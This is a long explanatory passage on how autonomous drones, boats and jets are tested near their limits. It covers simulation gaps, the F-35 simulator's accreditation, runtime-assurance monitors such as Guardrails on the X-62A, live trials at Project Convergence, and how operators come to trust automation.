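A software-in-the-loop run can still omit much of what affects the real machine. *Implementation and Software-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Trans-Domain Digital Twin Architecture* (2026) describes such a test of a drone meant to navigate without live satellite positioning. The virtual sensors did not fully reproduce the effects of vibration, temperature and electromagnetic interference, and the testers did not check for motor stalls or delays. They included random sensor noise but turned off artificial gyroscope drift. In tests of a patrol boat suspected of having a drifting position estimate,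 that setting could hide the fault in every run.

In a hardware-in-the-loop run, engineers connect real equipment, such as a boat's onboard computer, to a simulated sea. This can expose timing and wiring faults that a software-only simulation would not reveal. *Solgenia* (2025) compares such runs with real trips by an autonomous test vessel on the Rhine. The vessel's motion was similar in both, even in a strong current, but river trips provide little evidence about whether the match would hold in waves several metres high.

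Testers can also take the real boat to sea and simulate the traffic. In a mixed live, virtual and constructive test, the patrol boat might manoeuvre in real waves while a computer adds an imaginary ferry to its radar data and an officer ashore steers a second simulated ship. The boat can then practise near-collisions without endangering a real ship. However, because the ferry is added directly to the data, the boat does not have to detect it among wave echoes, and a boat that passes this test may still fail to detect a real ferry.

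Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception*, used this limitation to their advantage. They wrote a module that imitates the camera detections of a 36-kilogram catamaran designed to collect floating waste. Because they used the module both in simulation and on the water, they could attribute differences between the two to the boat's motion rather than its vision. They then also tested the boat with its real camera.

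### Measured gaps

Batista and colleagues compared matched simulated and field runs under 14 kinds of disturbance. The real boat reached its targets to within centimetres, but it performed worse than in simulation, mainly because the simulator did not model the thrusters well enough. The researchers had measured thrust at fixed settings, but when they examined the motor signals, they found a built-in limiter that slowed every change of thrust.

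Thrusters also caused problems for a one-metre model ship. In *Digital-physical testbed for ship autonomy studies in the Marine Cybernetics Laboratory basin* (2025), researchers ran the same control software in a simplified simulation and in a tank of calm water. The typical position error was about 6 centimetres in simulation and 18 in the tank. They considered this acceptable for early development, when the aim was only to check that the software worked on a physical vessel.

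For small drones, engineers have eliminated much of the difference between simulated and real flights by correcting mundane errors. *Task-Driven Closed-Loop Design Optimization of Passively Morphing Quadrotors* (2026) compares 50 simulated and 50 real flights in which a drone touches the sides of a narrow gap while flying through it. The simulation underestimated the drone's maximum tilt just afterwards by 42% and its maximum rate of rotation by 15%. The real drone was 20% heavier than the simulated one, and its motors responded about 14 milliseconds late. After the researchers corrected the mass and inertia and fitted the motor model to flight logs, the errors fell to 4% and 6%. Testing the corrected simulator against new flights would be a stronger check.

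The choice of simulator also matters. In paired flights of a popular palm-sized drone, the simulator in *Crazyflow* (2026) predicted the drone's position to within centimetres, with an error at least 46% smaller than that of widely used alternatives. These figures come from the middle lap of three, which the researchers chose to reduce the effects of starting and stopping, but the patrol boat's testers would be at least as interested in abrupt changes.

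Errors in vision can be harder to notice. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta, 2026) describes tests of a small rover that steers by camera, using a neural network. The researchers searched for small patches of noise that would make it steer wrongly, then tried a sample on the real rover. Of the patches that caused a failure in simulation, 95% also did so in reality. But a third of the patches that made the real rover fail had not caused a failure in simulation.

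This gives a rough limit on how strongly a simulated pass counts as evidence. If a third of real failures look like passes in the simulator, a simulated pass multiplies the odds of a real pass by at most 1 / 0.33, or about 3, even if the simulator never raises a false alarm. The limit applies to this rover and this kind of noise. The 95% figure generalises even less well, because it depends on how many of the sampled patches were harmful, and they came from a search designed to find harmful ones.

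Faults found in simulation can also be false. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) reports field tests of faults that an automated search had found in simulated small drones. Several appeared on the real drones, including some that months of ordinary testing had missed, while other results exposed flaws in the simulator. Repeating a failing run in different simulators is one way to screen out false alarms. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) counts a failure as genuine only if it occurs in all three simulators. A military buyer who used this rule would discard a real fault if only one simulator was good enough to show it. A pass in all three is also weak evidence if they all leave out the same thing.

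None of the boats described here was tested in anything like sea state 5. *Sim2Sea* (2026) reports a successful transfer from simulation to a full-sized vessel on the open sea, but describes comparable studies of surface vessels as sparse and mostly limited to laboratories or other constrained settings. Even a simulator for seagoing boats may not cover conditions at the patrol boat's limits. The one in *Active Disturbance Rejection Control for Trajectory Tracking of a Seagoing USV* (2025) only goes up to sea state 4, with waves of up to 2.5 metres. Collecting data in precisely known waves is also expensive because it requires a wave tank.

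### Correcting the simulator with live runs

The most direct way to measure a simulator's error is to pair real runs with simulated ones. Testers take the boat out, record the waves, wind and traffic, recreate them in the simulator and compare the results. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) applies this to a car making a J-turn, reversing and then spinning to face the other way. A failed attempt could roll the car, so the researchers used simulation to choose where to test, measured the real car there and compared it with the simulator in matched conditions. The comparison revealed a defect that neither set of data showed alone.

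Paired runs can also correct a failure rate. A technique called prediction-powered inference starts with the failure rate in a large set of simulated runs. It then adds the average difference between live and simulated results in a smaller set of pairs:

corrected rate = simulated rate + average of (live result − simulated result)

where a failure counts as 1 and a pass as 0. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) adapts the technique to robots.

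Suppose the patrol boat fails 22% of 10,000 simulated runs. The testers pick 100 of those runs at random and repeat them at sea. The boat fails both times in 19 of them, only at sea in 11, and only in simulation in one. It therefore fails 10 percentage points more often at sea than in simulation, so the corrected failure rate is 32%. The live runs alone would give 30%, because the runs the testers picked happened to be slightly easier than average.

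The margin of error is about 6.5 percentage points, compared with 9 for the live runs alone. With the simulator, 100 live runs are about as informative as 190 without it. This is useful when each live run takes a day at sea, but it is far less than 10,000 simulated runs might suggest. The gain depends on how well the simulator predicts the result of each run. If it often predicts the wrong result, the testers gain almost nothing, even if its average failure rate is about right.

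The simple margin of error also assumes that the testers fixed the number of live runs beforehand. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) combines simulation with bounds that remain valid when testers check the results after every run and stop whenever they like. Chen and Weng have so far demonstrated this on synthetic examples.

These corrections hold only for the range of conditions from which testers drew the live runs. If rough weather kept the boat in harbour and all 100 pairs come from calm water, they provide no correction for sea state 5. To go further, engineers can model the discrepancy itself:

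real result = simulated result + δ(x) + chance variation

Here x stands for the conditions and δ(x) for the simulator's error under them. Engineers estimate δ where they have live data and widen the error bars for conditions further from that data.

Suppose the result of interest is how far the boat stays from another vessel, and many live runs at sea state 3 show that the simulator is accurate there. The engineers describe δ with a Gaussian process and assume that, far from any live data, the simulator's error has a standard deviation of 40 metres. At d steps of sea state from the live data, the standard deviation is then

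40 × √(1 − e^(−d²/ℓ²)) metres

where ℓ sets how quickly the error can change. With ℓ = 2, this gives 19 metres at sea state 4 and 32 metres at sea state 5. If the simulator predicts that the boat will clear a ferry by 90 metres in sea state 5, there is about a 10% chance that the true distance would be under the 50-metre limit.

With ℓ = 4, the standard deviation at sea state 5 is only 19 metres, and the chance of exceeding the limit is less than 2%. The live data from sea state 3 can't show which value of ℓ is right. Both calculations also assume that the error changes smoothly, which would be wrong if waves began to break over the radar mast at sea state 5. A few live runs at sea state 5 would be far more useful than a better formula.

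### The F-35 Joint Simulation Environment

The best-known recent attempt to validate a military simulator for conditions that live tests could not provide was for the F-35, a piloted fighter. US testers wanted to know how it would perform against dense, layered defences with a potential enemy's latest weapons. In some live missions on open-air ranges, they used machines that imitate enemy radar signals. But the ranges lacked the most modern threat systems, and testers could not assemble enough threats there at once.

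The Pentagon therefore needed the Joint Simulation Environment at Naval Air Station Patuxent River in Maryland. Pilots sit in simulated cockpits, and a digital model of the F-35 from its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, runs inside a model of the battle. According to the fiscal 2021 edition of *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, a yearly review by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), a government team took over the simulation work from Lockheed Martin in 2015 and expected to finish in 2017. The schedule then slipped by nearly a year every year for six years.

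Much of the difficulty lay in validating the simulator, which required engineers to compare it, part by part and as a whole, with data from real F-35 flights. Fick, then the programme's head, told Congress that the aim was to "exactly duplicate what I would have seen in open air", Defense Daily reported. In August 2020 the programme office concluded that the simulator did not fully represent the aircraft and that testers could not use it until engineers fixed it, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. An outside technical review in 2021 found that the project needed more money and staff.

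The programme's executive committee accredited the simulator "with limitations" on September 1, 2023, when it still had 65 known deficiencies, some of them in the models of the aircraft, the battlespace and the threats. The test office examined how the programme had allowed for these deficiencies and judged that testing could go ahead. The fiscal 2023 edition of DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* lists 64 trials: 11 of defence against aircraft, 22 of defence against cruise missiles, and 31 that combined attacks on aircraft, ground targets and air defences. The team finished the trials on September 21. By then, manufacturers had built more than 900 F-35s (Breaking Defense, 2023).

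In testimony to Congress, Schmidt (2024), who directed the test office, called the whole test programme adequate to evaluate the aircraft's mission capability in the planned scenarios. This was a judgement about the testing, not the aircraft. The programme included 89 open-air missions and 75 live weapon events as well as the simulator trials. The detailed results are classified, and POGO's *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions* reports that censors had blacked out the overall conclusions in the version of the final report that a watchdog group obtained. Outsiders therefore can't check how well the F-35 did in the simulator, or how much the 65 deficiencies mattered.

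The F-35 case supports using simulation for evidence that no test range could supply, but it also shows how little evidence a simulation may produce. Even success in all 64 trials would have shown, at 95% confidence, only that the aircraft fails in fewer than about 4.6% of such missions. Flight data could validate the model of the F-35 much better than the model of a battle that nobody has fought. Testers could run many more simulated missions with software in control, as on the X-62A, a modified F-16, but software might be less likely than a pilot to notice that a simulated radar was behaving oddly.

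The accreditation also applied to only one version of the aircraft. New F-35 software requires a new digital model and a new round of validation. Engineers began integrating the next model in August 2024, and its accreditation is planned for early fiscal 2027, according to DOT&E's fiscal 2025 review, *F-35 Lightning II*. If a navy updated its patrol boat's software every month, a two-year validation process would always end after the navy had replaced the software being validated.

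## What have live trials at the edge shown?

Live trials can expose faults that a simulator leaves out, but they are slow and expensive, and armed forces and manufacturers often stage them for an audience. A successful trial is weak evidence unless the system could have failed and someone would have reported the failure.

### Tests and demonstrations

In a test, the machine has a real chance of failing and the testers report the result either way, whereas the organisers of a demonstration arrange the conditions so that the machine will probably succeed.

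Suppose the patrol boat's builders invite an admiral to watch it avoid a ferry. They choose sea state 1 and a clear satellite signal, and the ferry's captain knows the plan. A sound boat might succeed 999 times in 1,000, and a boat with the navigation fault 995 times. The likelihood ratio for a success is 0.999 / 0.995, or about 1.004, so an admiral who arrived 50% confident in the boat should leave 50.1% confident, though watching it avoid the ferry will probably raise the admiral's confidence by more than that.

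David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University who studies how people work with automation, has popularised the warning that engineers with modern tools can demonstrate almost anything if they make the conditions ideal enough. He calls this Doyle's catch, after the control theorist John Doyle. Most of the work lies in making a system robust enough for conditions that are not ideal, and people tend to underestimate how much of that work remains. *Releasing the Adaptive Power of Human Systems* (Woods, 2015) gives an example of this optimism from 1984: "A little more technology will be enough, this time".

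A demonstration can still show that something is possible. In *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, Jacobs describes an event that the start-up Scout AI held in central California. After receiving a command, an AI model with more than 100 billion parameters planned a strike and gave orders to smaller models on an off-road vehicle and its drones. The vehicle drove to its launch point and released the drones, and one of them blew up an unarmed truck, all without human intervention. This is evidence that such models can carry out a strike from start to finish.

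The event provides much less evidence of reliability. At 95% confidence, one success in one attempt is consistent with a success rate as low as 5%. The account does not include the number of attempts, so earlier failures may have gone unreported. Scout AI expects to need at least another year of development before the system is ready to deploy.

Many events fall somewhere between a test and a demonstration. One example is the US Army's Project Convergence, a series of exercises for trying out new technology. In 2020 the army flew reporters to Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona for the final day, where they watched live video of the action from a warehouse. This resembled a demonstration, but the general in charge of long-range artillery openly said of a new shell that "it didn't go off every time", according to Defense News' *At Project Convergence, the US Army experienced success and failure*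 (2020). Officials who admit failures are more believable when they report successes. However, outsiders could not estimate the shell's failure rate without knowing how many were fired.

### Taking a real machine to its limits

A live test at the edge can destroy the machine or kill someone. Runtime assurance reduces that risk by using a simpler program, which engineers have checked separately, to monitor the autonomous software and take over when the machine is about to leave safe limits. Testers can then run unproven software close to limits that would otherwise be too dangerous to approach.

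Many such monitors switch abruptly to a preset safe manoeuvre. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor called Guardrails that takes over gradually. They tried it on the X-62A, the modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test flight software.

Guardrails repeatedly predicts what would happen if the jet began a backup manoeuvre at once. In these flights, the manoeuvre was a level turn through 180 degrees. If the predicted path stays within every limit until the turn is complete, the jet is in a safe state. As the safety margin shrinks, the program replaces more of the pilot's command with the backup:

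command to the jet = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

When λ is 0, the pilot has full control, and when it is 1, the backup has full control. How early the program has to act depends on how tightly the jet can turn. The radius of a level turn is

R = V² / (g tan φ)

where V is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and φ is the bank angle. The turn also presses the pilot into the seat with 1 / cos φ times the usual weight. At 200 metres per second, a 60-degree bank gives a radius of 2.4 kilometres at 2 g, and a 75-degree bank gives 1.1 kilometres at 3.9 g. A jet heading straight for forbidden airspace must start turning at least one radius before it gets there. A lower limit on g-force therefore means that the program has to act sooner, so testers need to try the two limits together as well as separately.

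The Air Force Test Pilot School completed 14 test points in five flights over the California desert in September 2024. A human pilot flew the jet and tried to break limits that a program was meant to enforce. In one test, the program had to keep the jet between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and then descend through the floor. The floor was thousands of feet above the ground, so a failure would have hurt nobody. In other tests, the pilot flew towards a virtual fence, or towards the fence and the floor at once, and kept trying to roll towards the fence after the program had turned the jet away.

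Singletary and colleagues report a 100% success rate, but in the g-force test the jet exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g. Their mathematical model assumed that the g-force follows each command after a short delay and never overshoots, so the program only had to cap the command. The real jet did overshoot. The pilot had asked for far more than 4 g, so such a small excess was a good result for safety, but it was a failure if the criterion was that the jet must never exceed the limit. The mathematical guarantee applied to the model, and the flight test showed that the jet behaved slightly differently.

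Even 14 clean results would be too few to establish a low failure rate. If they were a random sample of flights, they would show at 95% confidence only that Guardrails fails less than about 19% of the time. The pilot was trying to cause failures, so the sample wasn't random and the successes are more impressive. However, AI software might produce commands that no human pilot would think of, such as rapid alternation between left and right.

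### Whose pass is it?

Runtime assurance has a cost for testers, because a pass may be due to the monitor and say little about the autonomous software. Suppose the patrol boat has a monitor that stops it before it comes within 50 metres of another vessel, and that the monitor prevents 90% of the failures that would otherwise occur. In the edge run from earlier, a sound boat would fail 10% of the time without the monitor and a flawed one 70%. With it, the possible results are:

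| Result of an edge run | Sound boat | Flawed boat | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No takeover, no failure | 90% | 30% | 3 |
| Takeover prevents a failure | 9% | 63% | 1/7 |
| Failure despite the monitor | 1% | 7% | 1/7 |

If the testers report only whether the boat broke the 50-metre limit, a boat with sound software passes 99% of the time and one with flawed software passes 93% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a pass drops from 3 to about 1.06, so a pass raises confidence that the software is sound from 50% to only 52%. If the testers also record every time the monitor takes over, the evidence is as strong as it was without the monitor. A buyer who hears that a boat with runtime assurance passed all its tests should ask how often the monitor took over.

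The monitor lowers the flawed boat's failure rate at the edge from 70% to 7%, which is an improvement if the claim is about the whole boat. The testers have to state whether it is.

Monitors can also take over needlessly. If this one did so in a fifth of the runs that would have gone well, a sound boat would have a successful takeover in 27% of runs and a flawed one in 69%. Such a takeover would then be much weaker evidence of a fault, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.39 instead of 1/7. The testers would also not know what the boat was about to do when the monitor stopped it. They could replay the moment in a simulator, but that would help only if the simulator reproduced the fault.

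The most dangerous case is when a monitor relies on the same bad information as the software. If both use the satellite signal to decide whether the boat has entered a neighbour's waters, a false signal could mislead both. The test log would show no takeover or failure, and an outside observer would have to track the boat's position to discover the mistake.

Testers still tend to avoid many of the hardest conditions even when a monitor constrains the system. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network rejoins a formation while a monitor keeps it inside a fenced area and away from the other aircraft. The plan allows only daytime flights with no adversary, and the testers would plan and simulate every scenario beforehand. These precautions are sensible, but passing the test would provide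 no direct evidence of how the system flies at night or under attack.

### The F-16's automatic pull-up

The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system has a long record in both edge tests and service. According to Singletary and colleagues, collisions with the ground are the leading cause of F-16 fatalities, and hard turns can disorient pilots or make them lose consciousness. The system compares the jet's path with the terrain. If it predicts a collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls up, acting for only a few seconds at a time.

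Such a system can act too late, which kills the pilot, or too early, which interferes with the mission. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and they may switch off a system that keeps pulling them up. Its designers therefore wanted it to wait until a competent pilot would already have pulled up. Test pilots flew an F-16 at the ground to check that the system acted in time, and low over rough terrain to check that it did not intervene unnecessarily.

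False activations matter so much because real emergencies are rare. Suppose a pilot is about to hit the ground on one flight in 100,000, and the system takes over needlessly on one flight in 1,000. Pilots would experience 100 false activations for every real one. To make the two equally common, engineers would have to reduce false activations to one flight in 100,000. By the clean-run rule, demonstrating that rate would take about 300,000 ordinary flights without a false activation. Staged low passes can reveal premature activations much sooner. The most useful passes come as close to the terrain as a pilot would on purpose, and testers can pair them with dives in which a pilot would pull up just too late.

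The US Air Force began fitting the system to its operational F-16s in 2014, and its developers credit it with saving more than ten pilots. In 2016 a student pilot blacked out during a hard turn over Arizona, and the jet dived towards the desert until the system pulled it out. This is strong evidence that the system works outside tests, because an unconscious pilot could not have recovered alone. But calculating a success rate would also require the number of emergencies in which the system should have acted and didn't, or acted too late.

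### AI dogfights

The same family of aircraft has been the main live testbed for AI in air combat. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, chose dogfights for its Air Combat Evolution programme because pilots must master basic manoeuvres before attempting harder missions, as *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) explains. The programme began with simulated one-on-one fights at close range, in which companies' AI agents flew against each other, DARPA-supplied opponents and expert human pilots.

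Engineers then put AI agents on the X-62A. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) describes flights in which an agent controlled the real jet while its adversaries and weapons were simulated. This setup tests, without risking a collision, whether the agent can cope with the jet's actual behaviour. According to DARPA, the aircraft made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and in September 2023 it flew dogfights against a real F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA did not announce who won. The X-62A carried safety pilots who could take control, but DARPA said they did not have to during the dogfights. As with the patrol boats, the absence of a takeover is more informative than the absence of a crash alone.

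The 21 flights are not one large sample, because the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software along the way. One team in the programme trained a new type of neural network and flew it live within six months, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025). This speed helps research, but evidence about one agent may not apply to the next.

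That work also lists real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative adversaries, and missions beyond air-to-air combat as things the X-62A lacks. The flights are therefore good evidence that AI can control a fast jet near another aircraft under supervision, but not that an agent could find an enemy by radar or fight through jamming. In May 2024 Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, rode in the X-62A while AI flew it. That suggests Kendall trusted the system, but one more supervised flight added little evidence that it was trustworthy, just as carrying relatives of the crew on a Boeing 737 Max flight added little evidence that the plane was safe.

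In May and June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab flew a Gripen E fighter under the control of an AI agent from the German company Helsing. The agent manoeuvred the jet against opponents beyond visual range and told the pilot aboard when to fire. Saab announced three flights, the last against a real Gripen. Like the X-62A flights, they showed that the agent could do the task in a real aircraft, but three flights are far too few to show how reliably it can do so.

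### Drone boats off California

US Navy trials in 2025 went wrong in more ordinary ways. In August, Reuters reported that a drone boat built by Saronic had stalled during a test off California. While officials worked on the software problem, a second drone boat, built by BlackSea Technologies, ran into its side, went over its deck and landed back in the water. Weeks earlier, a support boat had been towing another BlackSea drone boat when the drone suddenly accelerated, capsizing the support boat and throwing its captain into the sea.

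Reuters attributed the incidents to software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and separately supplied autonomy software. The incidents involved a stationary boat and a tow, which are ordinary events for a vessel rather than extreme conditions. Routine runs can find such faults before anyone pays for a storm trial.

The two incidents don't give a failure rate, because the Navy did not publish the number of runs. But they refute any claim that the boats, as their crews were then using them, could reliably detect a stopped vessel and stay still under tow. The incidents also involved several companies' products, and even if each component had passed its own tests, that would not have shown that the components worked together.

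In a later, more successful mission during the Iran war, US forces used a Saronic drone boat to rescue a stranded helicopter crew, according to 凤凰网's *奔向AI战争的美军，掉线了？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report. A real rescue is more convincing than a staged one because nobody arranged the conditions to suit the boat. But this is a single success, and news reports are more likely to cover a rescue than an uneventful failure to launch.

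### Ten days in the Mojave

The most widely reported recent trial is the Project Convergence exercise at Fort Irwin, California, from 20 to 29 July 2026. About 10,000 people tried out more than 90 technologies, concepts and types of unit, according to *Project Convergence Capstone 6 begins, advancing Army experimentation*, a release on DVIDS, the US military's media service. They spent the ten days in mock battles against an army regiment that specialises in playing the enemy. Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise* reports that a British brigadier considered this more demanding than a scripted simulation because the opponents could act freely.

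The heat caused much of the trouble. The Wall Street Journal report described temperatures near 43°C, overheated servers and batteries that would not recharge. Soldiers draped T-shirts soaked in ice water over faulty antennas. The temperature reportedly reached 50.5°C on the hottest day. Kommersant's *Маневры Армии США с применением дронов и ИИ пошли не по сценарию* (2026), a Russian account of the same exercise, adds that virtual maps of the terrain were not always available.

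One of the drones that overheated was Anduril's Bolt-M, a small aircraft that can watch a target and then destroy it by exploding. Sergeant Ramontez Bennett, who flew it, told DefenseScoop that the longer it stayed in the air, the hotter it became (*More reach, more to carry, more to learn*, 2026). A gust could also push it into a hillside, and it lost its signal behind mountain ridges. Anduril confirmed the overheating and said it was working on software, hardware and operating procedures for extreme environments.

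Anduril had already tested the drone in heat and cold, according to 凤凰网. Those tests evidently did not reveal how it would behave in the desert, which combined high temperatures with direct sun, dust, wind, ridges and soldiers who needed to keep watching a target. Heat did not stop the Perimeter 8, a water-cooled hybrid-electric drone that worked by day and night, so the problem was with particular designs rather than drones in general.

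Enemy jamming disrupted video from some drones until soldiers flew them higher, but a Shadow drone kept its connection when the opposing side tried to disrupt its frequencies. The title of ArcticToday's *Jammed and confused* suggests that jamming had also caused trouble at a Pentagon drone trial near Fairbanks in June 2025.

Some apparent failures are harder to interpret. Bennett had flown the Bolt-M less than half its advertised range of more than 12 miles, but soldiers had to share the airspace with other aircraft, and they restricted flights to save batteries and avoid losing drones. The short flights therefore don't show that the drone couldn't have gone further. In one case, five small drones had to turn back because three helicopters carrying senior army officials had entered their airspace.

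The manufacturers dispute other results. A drone from Theiss UAV Solutions took ten minutes to get airborne after its battery had charged, while Ukrainian soldiers can launch one of similar size in under a minute. The company's founder said three minutes is normal and blamed possible gaps in training, another firm's radio parts and the drones' age of over three years. Another soldier reported that a Teledyne drone, the Rogue 1, took up to ten minutes to assemble and had a 30-second delay. The manufacturer called the delay "suspect" and said its staff had very little time to train the operators.

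A ten-minute launch doesn't show that a drone is bad if an untrained soldier would take that long to launch a good one. The army had kept manufacturers out of the training area so that soldiers would have to fight without their support. This made the exercise more realistic, but it made it harder for manufacturers to tell an operator's mistake from a malfunction. The distinction may matter less to someone deciding whether to send the drones to war, because a drone that works only with training its users haven't had does not yet meet Tate's condition that people dependably employ a system correctly.

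The same exercise also produced good results. One lieutenant's platoon had lost two armoured vehicles in the mock battle and had only one left, plus a few soldiers on foot. They set up a drone in a corner of the valley and "destroyed" passing enemy vehicles without exposing themselves. A scout said his team had not crashed a drone at Fort Irwin since it began using a range-extending antenna.

Little of this is evidence about autonomy. According to 凤凰网, soldiers flew the drones by hand with no AI assistance. DefenseScoop, however, reports that some drones could track targets automatically or return by themselves after losing their signal, and that swarm software let one operator fly three. In both accounts, soldiers chose the targets. The exercise also included driverless trucks and an autonomous Cessna, but the reports give no failure rates for them. The trial's best-supported finding is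 that heat, terrain and wind can stop a mission before the quality of the autonomous software matters.

The exercise also shows how quickly officials can judge a trial a success. Senior army leaders did so on the day it ended and said they expected to send parts of its new command network to more units. A week later, Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert* (2026) reported that military leaders said the network had proved effective. The army's own test command was still working on the results when DefenseScoop asked in August what the exercise had shown about the network. The leaders may be right, but outsiders had no data to check their claims. For the drones, outsiders had individual accounts but not the number of flights, so they could not calculate how often any model failed.

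### Teaching operators where the limits are

Soldiers at Fort Irwin learned by trial and error how long the Bolt-M could hover, how high to fly over jammers and where to put an antenna. Anduril gave them a "cheat sheet" for overheating. *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lyons, Clark and colleagues, 2017) proposes teaching operators such limits deliberately, through graded scenarios that also test the machine.

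Operators would start with easy scenarios and plenty of help. An instructor might slow the action, point out what they had missed or ask them to explain why the machine behaved as it did. As they improved, the scenarios would get harder and the instructor would help less. Operators would see the machine do some tasks well and others badly, with good and poor communications, and with missing or conflicting information. For the patrol boat, a duty officer might first watch it avoid a ferry in calm water, then watch its position estimate drift during 10 minutes of jamming, and finally decide whether to take control after 25 minutes in rough water.

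The proposal addresses a real gap, because mapping the boat's limits is of little use if the officer on duty doesn't know them. But Lyons and colleagues only argue for the method and report no trial of it. Teaching and testing, its two purposes, can also conflict, because a teacher adjusts the difficulty to the student and offers hints, while a tester needs fixed conditions and no help. If an instructor makes the next scenario harder after each success and easier after each failure, the team will eventually succeed about half the time, however good the boat is. The pass rate is then almost useless as a measure of performance, although the level of difficulty the team reached may be informative. DefenseScoop observed a related trade-off at Fort Irwin, where the army tried to test new equipment against a free-thinking enemy while its soldiers were still learning to use it.

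One solution is to use the same scenarios in separate sessions for testing and training. Testers could first run them with trained operators, no software changes and no hints. Instructors could then use the recorded failures to teach new operators. This would cost more than combining the sessions, but it would keep evidence about the boat separate from evidence about its crew.

Graded scenarios could also mislead operators about how often the boat fails. An officer who watches it fail in half of a set of difficult runs may conclude it is unreliable everywhere. Lyons and colleagues suggest tracking the machine's true reliability and showing it to trainees, which would help if testers know the failure rate for each situation.

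Experiments support some parts of the proposal. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) gave 24 people an automated aid for diagnosing faults in a simulated process plant. Those who had experienced failures of the aid during training checked its advice more carefully than those who had not, but they still did not always check it enough. This small laboratory experiment is also only indirect evidence of how an officer would behave on a long night watch.

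Seeing errors can also make people rely on a machine too little. Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) found that people who had seen an automated aid make mistakes distrusted even reliable aids unless they were told why the aid might err. The explanation increased their trust even when that trust was unwarranted. An instructor who explains every failure could therefore lead operators to trust a machine too much.

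The effect of an explanation may depend on its timing. Lyons and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot guided people to a meeting room in a virtual building, and then an emergency began. People who had seen the robot make navigation errors on the way tended not to follow it to the exit. An explanation or apology straight after the error made no difference, but the same words just before people chose whether to follow the robot fully restored their trust, although it was no more reliable than before. A navy could time its boats' messages in the same way, but this could persuade an officer to rely on a boat that is about to fail.

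Evidence from real operators is scarcer. In a 2016 case study by Lyons and others, test pilots' trust in the F-16's ground-collision system depended partly on how well it avoided needless activations, on whether it recovered the jet much as a pilot would, and on training that let them see and check its reliability. This supports letting operators experience a system near its limits. But test pilots know far more about their aircraft than most operators do, and a case study can't separate the effect of the training from that of a system that worked well.

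People also need to be ready when automation fails. Lyons and colleagues cite a review of many experiments, which found that performance after a failure tended to drop most with the most highly automated systems. In 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, which Hawley (2017) attributes to a complex mix of human and machine failures.

To find out whether graded scenarios improve reliance, researchers would have to measure more than trust. Suppose two groups of duty officers each face the same 100 situations, and the patrol boat would fail in 20 of them if left alone. Officers who trained on its failures take control in 18 of those 20 cases, but also in 40 of the 80 where the boat would not have failed. Officers with ordinary training take control in 8 of the 20 and 4 of the 80. If taking control always prevents the failure, the first group has 2 failures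 and 40 needless interventions, and the second has 12 failures and 4 needless interventions. The first group trusts the boat less, but whether it relies on the boat better depends on whether preventing 10 more failures is worth 36 more needless interventions. The answer may be obvious if each failure is a collision, but it is much less obvious if each needless intervention lets an enemy vessel escape.

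## Can test results be carried over to situations nobody tested?

A duty officer may know how the patrol boat did in 100 test situations, but the next patrol may bring a different one. Testers can try only a tiny share of the possible combinations, so almost every decision to use the boat relies on results from other conditions. Devitt compares this with a soldier's basic training. Completing it earns the soldier trust for certain activities with certain people, but extending that trust to other work requires a further argument.

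### Filling the gaps between tests

Suppose the boat clears a ferry by 90 metres after 20 minutes of jamming and by 80 metres after 28 minutes, and nobody has tested the times in between. If each extra minute of jamming can change the clearance by at most L metres, the smallest possible clearance between the two tests is

(90 + 80 − 8L) / 2 metres

If L is 5, this comes to 65 metres, so the two passes are enough to show that the boat stays outside the 50-metre limit everywhere between them. If L is 10, it comes to 45 metres, so the boat could break the limit between the two tests even though it passed both comfortably. Beyond 28 minutes, the testers have a result on only one side, and the clearance could be down to 50 metres after 34 minutes even if L is 5.

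Engineers can't determine L from the two results, but they may be able to work it out from physics, since a position error can grow only as fast as the sensors drift. This reasoning fails wherever the software makes a choice. If the boat passes behind the ferry when its position error is small but ahead of it when the error is larger, the clearance might drop from 85 metres to 30 within a minute.

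Test results may also stop applying when the boat itself changes. After a software update, earlier results apply only if engineers can show that the update did not change the relevant behaviour. Some systems change even without an update, because they learn or keep information from earlier missions.

The hardest requirement to meet is a complete list of the conditions that matter. If both runs took place in June, they provide no evidence about ice on the radar mast, and testers can't tell from the results that ice was left out. Even with a complete list, most patrols are unusual in at least one condition. If the boat's ten conditions vary independently, all ten are within the middle 90% of their usual range on only 35% of patrols (0.9¹⁰).

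### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Patriot is a ground-based system for shooting down missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft in this war, but its crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. Patriot did its main job very well. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused any damage.

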